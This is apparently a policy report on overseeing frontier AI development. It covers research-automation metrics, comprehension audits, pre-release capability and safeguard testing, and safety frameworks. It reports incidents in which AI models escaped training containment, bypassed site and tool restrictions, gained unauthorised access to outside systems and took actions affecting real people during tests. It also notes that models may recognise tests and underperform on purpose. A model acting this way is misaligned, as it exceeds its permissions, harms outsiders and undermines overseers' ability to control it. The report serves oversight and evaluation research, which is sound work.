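Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, and name four promising subjects for it: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. Compute figures are sensitive for the same commercial reasons as reports on training runs, and answers about AI use in high-stakes decisions could expose a company's strategy. News of subversion attempts could damage trust in the company's products and reveal weaknesses. Capital share is less sensitive and easy to calculate from existing accounts.

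*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a collective action problem in which a company that is the only one to share such figures risks helping its competitors or attracting regulation. A reporting requirement for all companies, or an agreement among them, would reduce that risk.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals. This would protect each company, but it could hide a company that had gone much further than the others, which is the one officials most need to know about. If three companies of equal size used 10%, 10% and 70% of their research compute for internal AI work, officials would see only an industry figure of 30%. Totals are adequate for following the general pace of automation, but a government that may have to intervene needs figures for each company.

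Companies' reports on how far they have automated their research also need to be checked, since a company that fears intervention could understate its automation. Independent assessors embedded in the company could compare its reports with its records. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Checking the metrics of research automation would be a natural addition.

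### What companies disclose now

The most widely quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes, and Bodkin and colleagues collected the companies' statements about it. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its software as of May 2026, and OpenAI's figure is 80%. Google reports 75% of new code, up from the 50% that Chan and colleagues cited in March.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research has become, partly because AI makes it easy to write more code. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from AI projects and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. If someone with that increase still wrote as much code by hand as before, AI would have written 65% of their code without replacing any of their earlier work. Writing code is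 also only part of research. If it took 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would work at most 1.7 times as fast.

Self-reported speed-ups have other weaknesses. Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate a new tool, then underrate it once they are used to it, and may stop counting a task as theirs once AI does it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. AI help brought no significant gain in efficiency on average, and it weakened the developers' understanding of the code. The result makes frontier company researchers' own estimates weak evidence of a speed-up, though it does not show that they gain nothing from AI, because learning a library differs from an expert's daily work. Surveys are more useful for comparing teams, because similar errors may partly cancel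 out. If safety researchers consistently reported much smaller gains than those who train new models, that would be a reason to investigate.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. These figures are more informative than measures based on lines of code because they cover whole tasks, though they depend on how Anthropic classifies its own work. OpenAI has published measures of productivity, the pace of experiments, and how often its agents succeed or need a person to step in. Neither company has named a level at which any of these figures would lead it to limit automation.

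A person can also approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and they have no idea why, and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed that progress be conditional on that understanding. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and study it. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up. Those people meet with the auditors for perhaps 90 minutes and explain, without AI help, how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail.

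At least one person must be able to show thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the software and the research process. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole industry lacks that knowledge.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing the work, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release systems, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result, because fear would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

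Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, auditors need 45 audits for a 90% chance. A modest programme would therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a single badly understood system unless auditors chose it for its importance.

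No frontier company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, with about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of company staff time. The estimate excludes training the auditors and arranging access.

Their evidence that attention is declining comes from the same public code. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers made per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on other changes. The growth in code could explain much of this fall, since the same number of comments spread over 2.8 times as much code would reduce the rate to about 35%. Each line still gets less scrutiny, but reviewers have not necessarily become less careful, and frontier companies may work differently from public projects.

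The main disagreement is over whether people need to understand the work at all. Some researchers aim for fully automated AI research, with AI systems checking one another. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such checking to be adequate, and that companies should require human understanding until somebody does. A company that stops work after a failed audit may fall behind its competitors, which gives it a motive to weaken the standard. Auditors who depend on the company for income may go along with this. Bodkin and colleagues therefore favour a legal mandate and accredited outside auditors in the long run. For now, they propose a pilot without binding consequences, which is the right order because nobody yet knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade.

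### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in late summer 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its agents compromised accounts on outside services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced in August. Under these rules, automated monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

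On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the barriers around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and planned to resume after validating its fixes and testing them against further attacks. It decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

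OpenAI had tested its monitoring in July by replaying a small set of cases from internal use in which a model had misbehaved. It found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. Chan and colleagues propose a similar oversight test, which measures detection. In September, detection worked but the automatic shutdown failed. None of the fourteen metrics directly measures how long a company takes to stop a run. Regular drills would have been the best early indicator, because one that included the automatic shutdown could have exposed the fault before a real emergency.

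Having AI models attack the barriers might have revealed the gap. After the September escape, the company set its strongest models to attack its new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. The number and severity of the routes found in such exercises would be a useful indicator for any company that trains models in a supposedly closed environment.

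In October OpenAI tightened its rules by ending internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work. Research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). OpenAI has also begun to develop safety cases for its training runs. These are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

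The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or an automated system orders the shutdown. With the September delays for the alert and its acknowledgement, a working shutdown would have ended the run about 19 minutes after the model got out, and nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem. A government should therefore ask for the total time from the start of the activity to the end of the run.

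### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

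A permission list might have exposed this problem earlier, but only if Anthropic had compared it with logs of what the model did, because written permissions and actual practice can differ. For example, if the list allowed Claude to submit forms on live websites only with human approval, a program could search the logs for every form Claude submitted without approval.

The count of subversion incidents might have left out some of these cases, because Chan and colleagues define an incident as an attempt to subvert the company's own research, for example by manipulating an evaluation. An unwanted form on an agency's website harms an outsider and may not affect the research. A government that adopts the metric should extend it to unauthorised actions against outside systems.

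Near misses could give an even earlier warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found errors in the setup of its test environments. Models had used some of these errors without compromising any outside system. Anthropic also introduced a program that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Monthly counts of setup errors and blocked attempts would show whether the risk was growing before anyone outside the company was harmed.

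All such counts depend on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A first search of about 141,000 records of Claude's work found three incidents. It missed a set of records containing a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found that one only in August, then widened the search to 481 million records. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company that had not searched would have reported none, so governments need to know how many records a company searched, and how, before they compare its incident count with another company's or with its own from the year before.

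## Testing a model before release

Testers find out what a model could do for an attacker by giving it hard tasks and trying to get past its safeguards. A company's records can't replace this testing because they cover only what the model has already done. If the testing is done before deployment, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or postpone the release.

### The work in order

The testing body and the developer begin by agreeing on access and confidentiality. Their agreement should specify the model version, the dates, the computing budget and the safeguards the developer will switch off. It should also specify what the testers may publish and whom they must warn if they find something serious. The head of the testing body and the developer's security and legal staff can negotiate most of this once, for all future models, so the talks do not use up testing time.

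Next, the officials responsible for managing the danger decide exactly what question the test should answer, with help from people who know how real attackers work. Testers can find out whether a model takes over an undefended network of 20 machines without help, using at most 100 million tokens, but "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of leading developers, describes preregistration, in which testers write down their methods, scoring rules and statistical analysis before they start. This stops them from picking a convenient measure afterwards. The guide warns that testers often discover faults in a design only by running it, so they need room to change the plan. If they record and date each change, readers can judge whether it was reasonable.

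Testers then choose the tests together with specialists in the field. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches, from cheapest to most expensive:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, testers can usually stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for an ability whose absence now holds attackers back, such as practical skill in a laboratory.
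- A threat simulation works through a large part of an attack from start to finish, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.

Bottleneck assessments usually cover one model at a time. But an attacker could combine a model that is good at planning with one that is good at details to get past an obstacle that neither could overcome alone.

The testing body's engineers carry out the elicitation. They give the model suitable tools and instructions, and practise on tasks that will not count towards the result. The developer's training staff know what has worked before, so they should advise the engineers. The Forum suggests matching the effort to the resources a realistic attacker would have, with some allowance for techniques that people will discover after release.

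The engineers also run the tests, putting the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which other systems it can reach (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). In August 2026, AISI disclosed an incident in which the isolation was incomplete. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model's safeguards against hacking were off, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

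AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring test runs in real time and reassessed their design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October. Restricting internet access makes tests safer but less realistic, since a model that fails without the internet might succeed for an attacker who has it.

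The testers interpret the results with the specialists who helped choose the tests, and a colleague who took no part in the runs should check their reasoning. The testers need to read the records of what the model did, because a score does not show why the model failed. A broken tool, a refusal or a lack of skill can each cause a failure, but only a lack of skill would delay a determined attacker for long. The testers need to check successes just as carefully, because models sometimes cheat on tests.

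Finally, the testers report to the officials who will use the result and to the developer, which may have weaknesses to fix. The report should give the model version, safeguards, tools, token budget, number of runs and margin of error, and list anything the testers had no time to examine. Some developers separate the people who test a model from those who decide on its release, so that testers can judge the evidence without pressure from the launch schedule. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a result be valid for a limited time, because better tools may let the same model succeed a few months later at tasks it failed.

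### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low, a few days and mostly computing | Whether the model has expert knowledge | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Task done by the model as an agent | Moderate, with expert time to build the task and computing for every run | Whether the model can do the whole task itself | Whether it would succeed against a real, defended target |
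| Uplift trial | High, months of work with many participants | Whether people do better with the model's help | Small effects, and the effects of newer models |
| Safeguard test | Moderate to high, mostly skilled attackers' time | How much effort it takes to get past the protections | Whether the answers would help an attacker |

Question sets take little human work to run because AI models can grade the answers. AISI has one set for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, and can ask every question ten times. On questions about fixing failed experiments, human experts scored 44% and the best models of 2025 scored roughly 83%. A novice can get expert advice from such a model but may still be unable to follow it.

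A model working as an agent has to act on its knowledge. Building a realistic task to test this takes experts a long time, but running it can be cheap. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated company network cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.5. Dividing a task into stages shows where models fail. In AISI's tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the best models of mid-2025 did well at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

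Testers have less shared guidance for more expensive tests. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing institutes, excluded safeguard tests and assessments that need experts from its best-practice document, and referred readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

The most direct way to test whether a model would help someone cause harm is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean a success rate of 54% for the group with models. But writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, and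 the largest public trial in a real laboratory had a much less striking result.

### The trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The AI group could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

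Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. The sessions took nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time in total, which explains why such trials are rare. Using a harmless virus, participants worked on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

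The preregistered main measure was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

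Other measures favoured the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success at a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

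A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group completed them. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

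A success rate of 6.6% means odds of about 0.07 to 1. Doubling those odds raises the success rate to 12.3%, and tripling them raises it to 17.4%. The trial would therefore have missed a rise from 6.6% to 12.3% nearly two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. They could also have chosen easier tasks or allowed more time, so that more people finished.

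The participants' behaviour helps explain why strong test scores did not lead to many more successes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. When participants needed particular DNA sequences, the models often supplied wrong ones, which a novice is unlikely to notice.

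People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In AISI's own unpublished laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether heavier use helps, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not let most novices carry out this work. It is weak evidence about whether they modestly increased success, and weaker still about the models of late 2026. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the researchers supplied, but could take longer than eight weeks or already have some training. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

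### How well safeguards hold

An uplift trial without filters measures how dangerous the model itself is. Safeguards determine whether the public can use its dangerous capabilities, so testers also need a version with all the protections the model will have on release. They pose as attackers and try to get this version to give answers that the developer's rules forbid.

By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Each method worked across many kinds of harmful request and produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Every system would have failed a pass-or-fail test, so AISI also records how much work an expert needs to get past the safeguards.

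By that measure, some developers had made great progress. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than 7 hours for the second. This was partly because the first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the second required the expert to develop a new method. An attacker who learns that method from someone else would not need the 7 hours. Developers therefore also need to notice attacks quickly and fix the weaknesses, and an expert's working time does not measure how well they do this.

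Simple, widely known methods bypassed the safeguards on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to bypass those on others. Safeguards against biological misuse were among the strongest, and the same model was often much easier to misuse for other purposes. Open-weight models were hard to protect because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it. A company's next model may therefore be less safe than its last, so a government has to test the safeguards of each new model.

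Even imperfect safeguards can give defenders time. If the safeguards keep a dangerous ability away from most attackers for some months, defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses. This helps less if an open-weight model will soon have that ability too.

### Why a single result can mislead

When a model completes a task, testers know that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability and adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more attempts or a little more training.

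When a model fails a test it could have passed, the most common reason is too little elicitation. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model for hacking tasks, and raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The model then also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%. If a government had set a warning level of 40%, this work could have raised a model's score from 32% to above that level. Testers can guard against underestimating a model by trying several token budgets and reporting the success rate at each. If success is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the model's limit and should say so. They can also add a margin for elicitation they had no time to do.

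A developer may also keep training the model while outsiders test a checkpoint, and the later version can be much stronger, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview. The remedy is to repeat a short set of tests on the exact version the developer will release, and to rerun the full set if the scores have changed. Some developers hope to use automatic measurements to confirm that late changes are small, but the Frontier Model Forum considers these methods unreliable so far.

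Test questions can leak into training data, and the model may then reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. If a model scores 80% on published questions and 60% on new ones of the same difficulty, the gap suggests that the published ones were in its training data. Testers can keep their questions private and replace them regularly, and the developer can search its training data for copies. However, outside scientists cannot check whether private questions measure what the tester thinks they do.

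A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Testers can make their tasks resemble real use and check the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but no method reliably detects this.

*Small samples.* Testers often run each task only a few times, and a model that never succeeds may have been unlucky. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no success in n runs is

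(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a model fails a task in all 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 failed runs, that limit falls to about 3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the runs cannot show that. In the tests behind its 2025 report, AISI usually ran each task ten times, and ten failures would leave a limit of 26%.

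Even a low success rate can matter, because attackers can try again. With a 3% chance each time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out such an attacker takes hundreds of test runs. At $85 each, 300 attempts at AISI's simulated network would cost about $25,500, a modest sum for an important release decision. But running every task 300 times would be wasteful. AISI has published a tool called optstop that repeats a test only until the estimate is precise enough.

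Running a model more times on one task reduces uncertainty only about that task. If a model fails 300 times on one simulated network, it will probably fail there the next time, but it might still succeed on a network with different weaknesses. Money for testing is therefore often better spent on new tasks once the first few dozen runs have given a clear result.

### How access and time limit conclusions

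A tester with an ordinary account can study the product that customers will get, but often cannot tell whether a model is unable to answer a question or unwilling to. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45% overall, but 75% on the questions it answered. To find out how well it can answer the 40 it refused, the tester would need a version without refusals.

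Testers can draw stronger conclusions when they have deeper access to a model. If they can train it further, they can estimate what someone who stole the weights could train it to do. If they can read its full reasoning, they can see whether it passed a test through skill or because of a flaw in the test. If they can search records of the training data, they can check whether test questions leaked into it.

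Giving outsiders access to a model's weights or technical information also creates a risk of theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that access to technical information makes auditors' conclusions more reliable but increases the security risk. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the audit somewhat less independent. Outside testers could work on the developer's premises and machines so that the weights stay there. They would then depend on the developer's equipment, and the developer might see which tests they run.

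The time available matters as much. The Frontier Model Forum gave typical periods in April 2025:

| Type of assessment | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model, mostly automated | Days |
| Bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Extra work after a worrying result | Additional time, with no fixed limit |

These figures come from developers testing their own models. Outside testers first have to learn how a new model works, and AISI spent two weeks just on improving elicitation for hacking. In a few days, outside testers can say whether a model looks stronger than the last one. In two weeks, they can probably answer one or two specific questions, but they would need more time for elicitation to support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

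Uplift trials take longer than any of these periods. The one by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out six months later, so even the 30-day access period in current US policy would be far too short. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials occasionally to measure the general level of risk, then using cheaper tests to judge where each new model stands. That is sensible, but the cheaper tests predict trial results less well as models change. A trial with mid-2025 models is weak evidence about a model that can check its own DNA sequences.

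How early testing should begin depends on the risk. An ability that mainly helps amateur criminals does little harm until the public can use the model, so testing close to release is early enough. A model that acts on its own, or that a foreign state might steal, can do harm before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. To test for those risks, testers need checkpoints from the training run, though a checkpoint may behave differently from the finished model.

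### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost early access to some American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations, not to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing a model before release.

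On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An American official justified it by saying that the developers were American companies and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld anything.

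The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that finds unknown software flaws could endanger any system whose owners have not yet fixed them, which is a reason to limit early access. This risk is a weaker reason to exclude a small team of government testers, who could help find those flaws. But testers can also cause harm by accident, as AISI's incident in August had shown.

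Testing in sequence also gives each government less time. If a developer allows four weeks for testing before release and American agencies take the first two, AISI has only two weeks left. The two governments could avoid this by testing together, as they did in late 2024 with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by the British AI minister, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

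Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, from the first report of the request to the reversal. The gap was probably more than a month for Anthropic's newest models, since the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. Two major releases fell within that period. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and they want it to do more work that doesn't depend on such access. A country that relies on AISI's findings also loses them whenever AISI loses access.

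### Who should do the testing

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, because it profits from a release | Strongest on its own model | Full, from the first checkpoint |
| Private evaluator | Moderate, because it often needs developers' fees or permission | Strong in its speciality | Whatever the contract allows |
| Government institute | Free of commercial pressure but exposed to politics | Strongest on threats to national security | By agreement in most countries |

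A developer can test every checkpoint and employs the engineers who know the model best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers therefore separate the staff who test from those who build, and some appoint reviewers to challenge the testers' methods. This makes careless or biased testing less likely, but everyone involved still works for a company that wants to release its model.

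Private evaluators can specialise and work with many developers, so they notice when one company's methods are weaker than another's. Their independence depends on who pays them and who decides what they may publish. Industry funding does not have to determine a study's results. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers had also registered their main measure in advance.

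Certification could also help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for testing companies, and that the national accreditation service certify the ones that meet them. Government departments would then have a list of reliable testers, and AI developers would have less reason to hire the most lenient tester.

Government institutes can use secret information about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do, which AISI named in 2024 as a particular strength of state-backed testers. This lets them ask better questions about weapons and cyberattacks. They have no product to sell, but a government may want good relations with a developer or its home country. The September dispute also showed how quickly a political decision can end an institute's access.

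The three can check one another more easily if they use the same tools. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Sharing it lets one team rerun another's test exactly, though a mistake in the software could then affect everyone's results.

These strengths suggest a way to divide the work. Developers should test broadly and early, since only they have every checkpoint. Private evaluators can repeat the most important of those tests and examine how the developer ran them. Government testers have too little time to repeat everything, so they should concentrate on safeguards and on questions that require secret knowledge. If two of these groups reach different conclusions, they should first check whether they used the same model version, tools and token budget, because a difference in any of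 these can change the results substantially.

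## Deciding what a test result requires

A test result affects a model's release only if somebody decides what should follow from it. A company that waits for the result before deciding may have to do so under pressure from a planned launch and close competitors. Many leading developers have therefore committed in advance by publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which protections.

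### If-then commitments

The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and if it cannot provide them, it stops. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* breaks this down into two measurements, a risk indicator for the danger and a control indicator for the protections:

if risk indicator ≥ R, then control indicator ≥ C, otherwise stop

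For hacking, R could be one completed attack on AISI's simulated company network, and C could be 40 hours of expert work to get past the model's safeguards. If a model completes the attack and an expert gets past its safeguards in 7 hours, the company holds the model back until the safeguards improve. The 40 hours are illustrative, and a company that chose this figure would have to show why safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk acceptable.

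Such a commitment requires little of a company until the capability appears, so people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the response. It also lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word, provided that R and C are measurable. If the policy requires only "adequate" safeguards, the company can decide afterwards what counts as adequate.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces these policies to an idea METR proposed in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. They also promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy.

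METR compared the twelve and counted how many contained each common part:

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Deployment protections | Measures against misuse | 12 |
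| Security of model weights | Measures against theft | 11 |
| Conditions for halting release | When the company holds a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it stops work on a model | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the policy | 12 |

According to METR's lists, only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. The other half of the published frameworks therefore lacked part of a complete if-then commitment.

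### Three frameworks on biological weapons

The table compares how three companies treat biological weapons. Their frameworks group these with chemical weapons and, in some cases, with radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) |
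| Lower threshold | CB-1: substantial help with known weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | CBRN uplift 1: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Higher threshold | CB-2: replacing the rare expertise that a novel weapon requires | Critical: letting an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | None |
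| Who decides | The company's leadership | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Biology safeguards for general users, with a less restricted version for approved organisations | High: safeguards before release and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security and misuse protections, reviewed before release |

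METR quotes the OpenAI and Google wording, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes who decides. Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, and two sets of published notes on that card give the company's thresholds. *Section 2* records that the model had probably crossed CB-1, because it could give "specific, actionable information" useful even to experts. *CB Threat Models* describes CB-2 as helping well-resourced expert teams with novel weapons that could do more damage than any past event.

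All three companies judge their own models, and none of these thresholds contains a number. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the results across all tasks were consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter in novices' success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. Even with a more precise estimate, OpenAI would have to define "meaningful" before anyone could tell whether the help met that standard.

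Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed without AI, that each generation of models adds 3 percentage points, and that a rise of 10 points crosses the threshold. The fourth generation would cross the threshold if measured against the fixed 5% baseline, because 17% of novices would succeed. A company that instead compared each model with the one before would find a rise of 3 points every time and never conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

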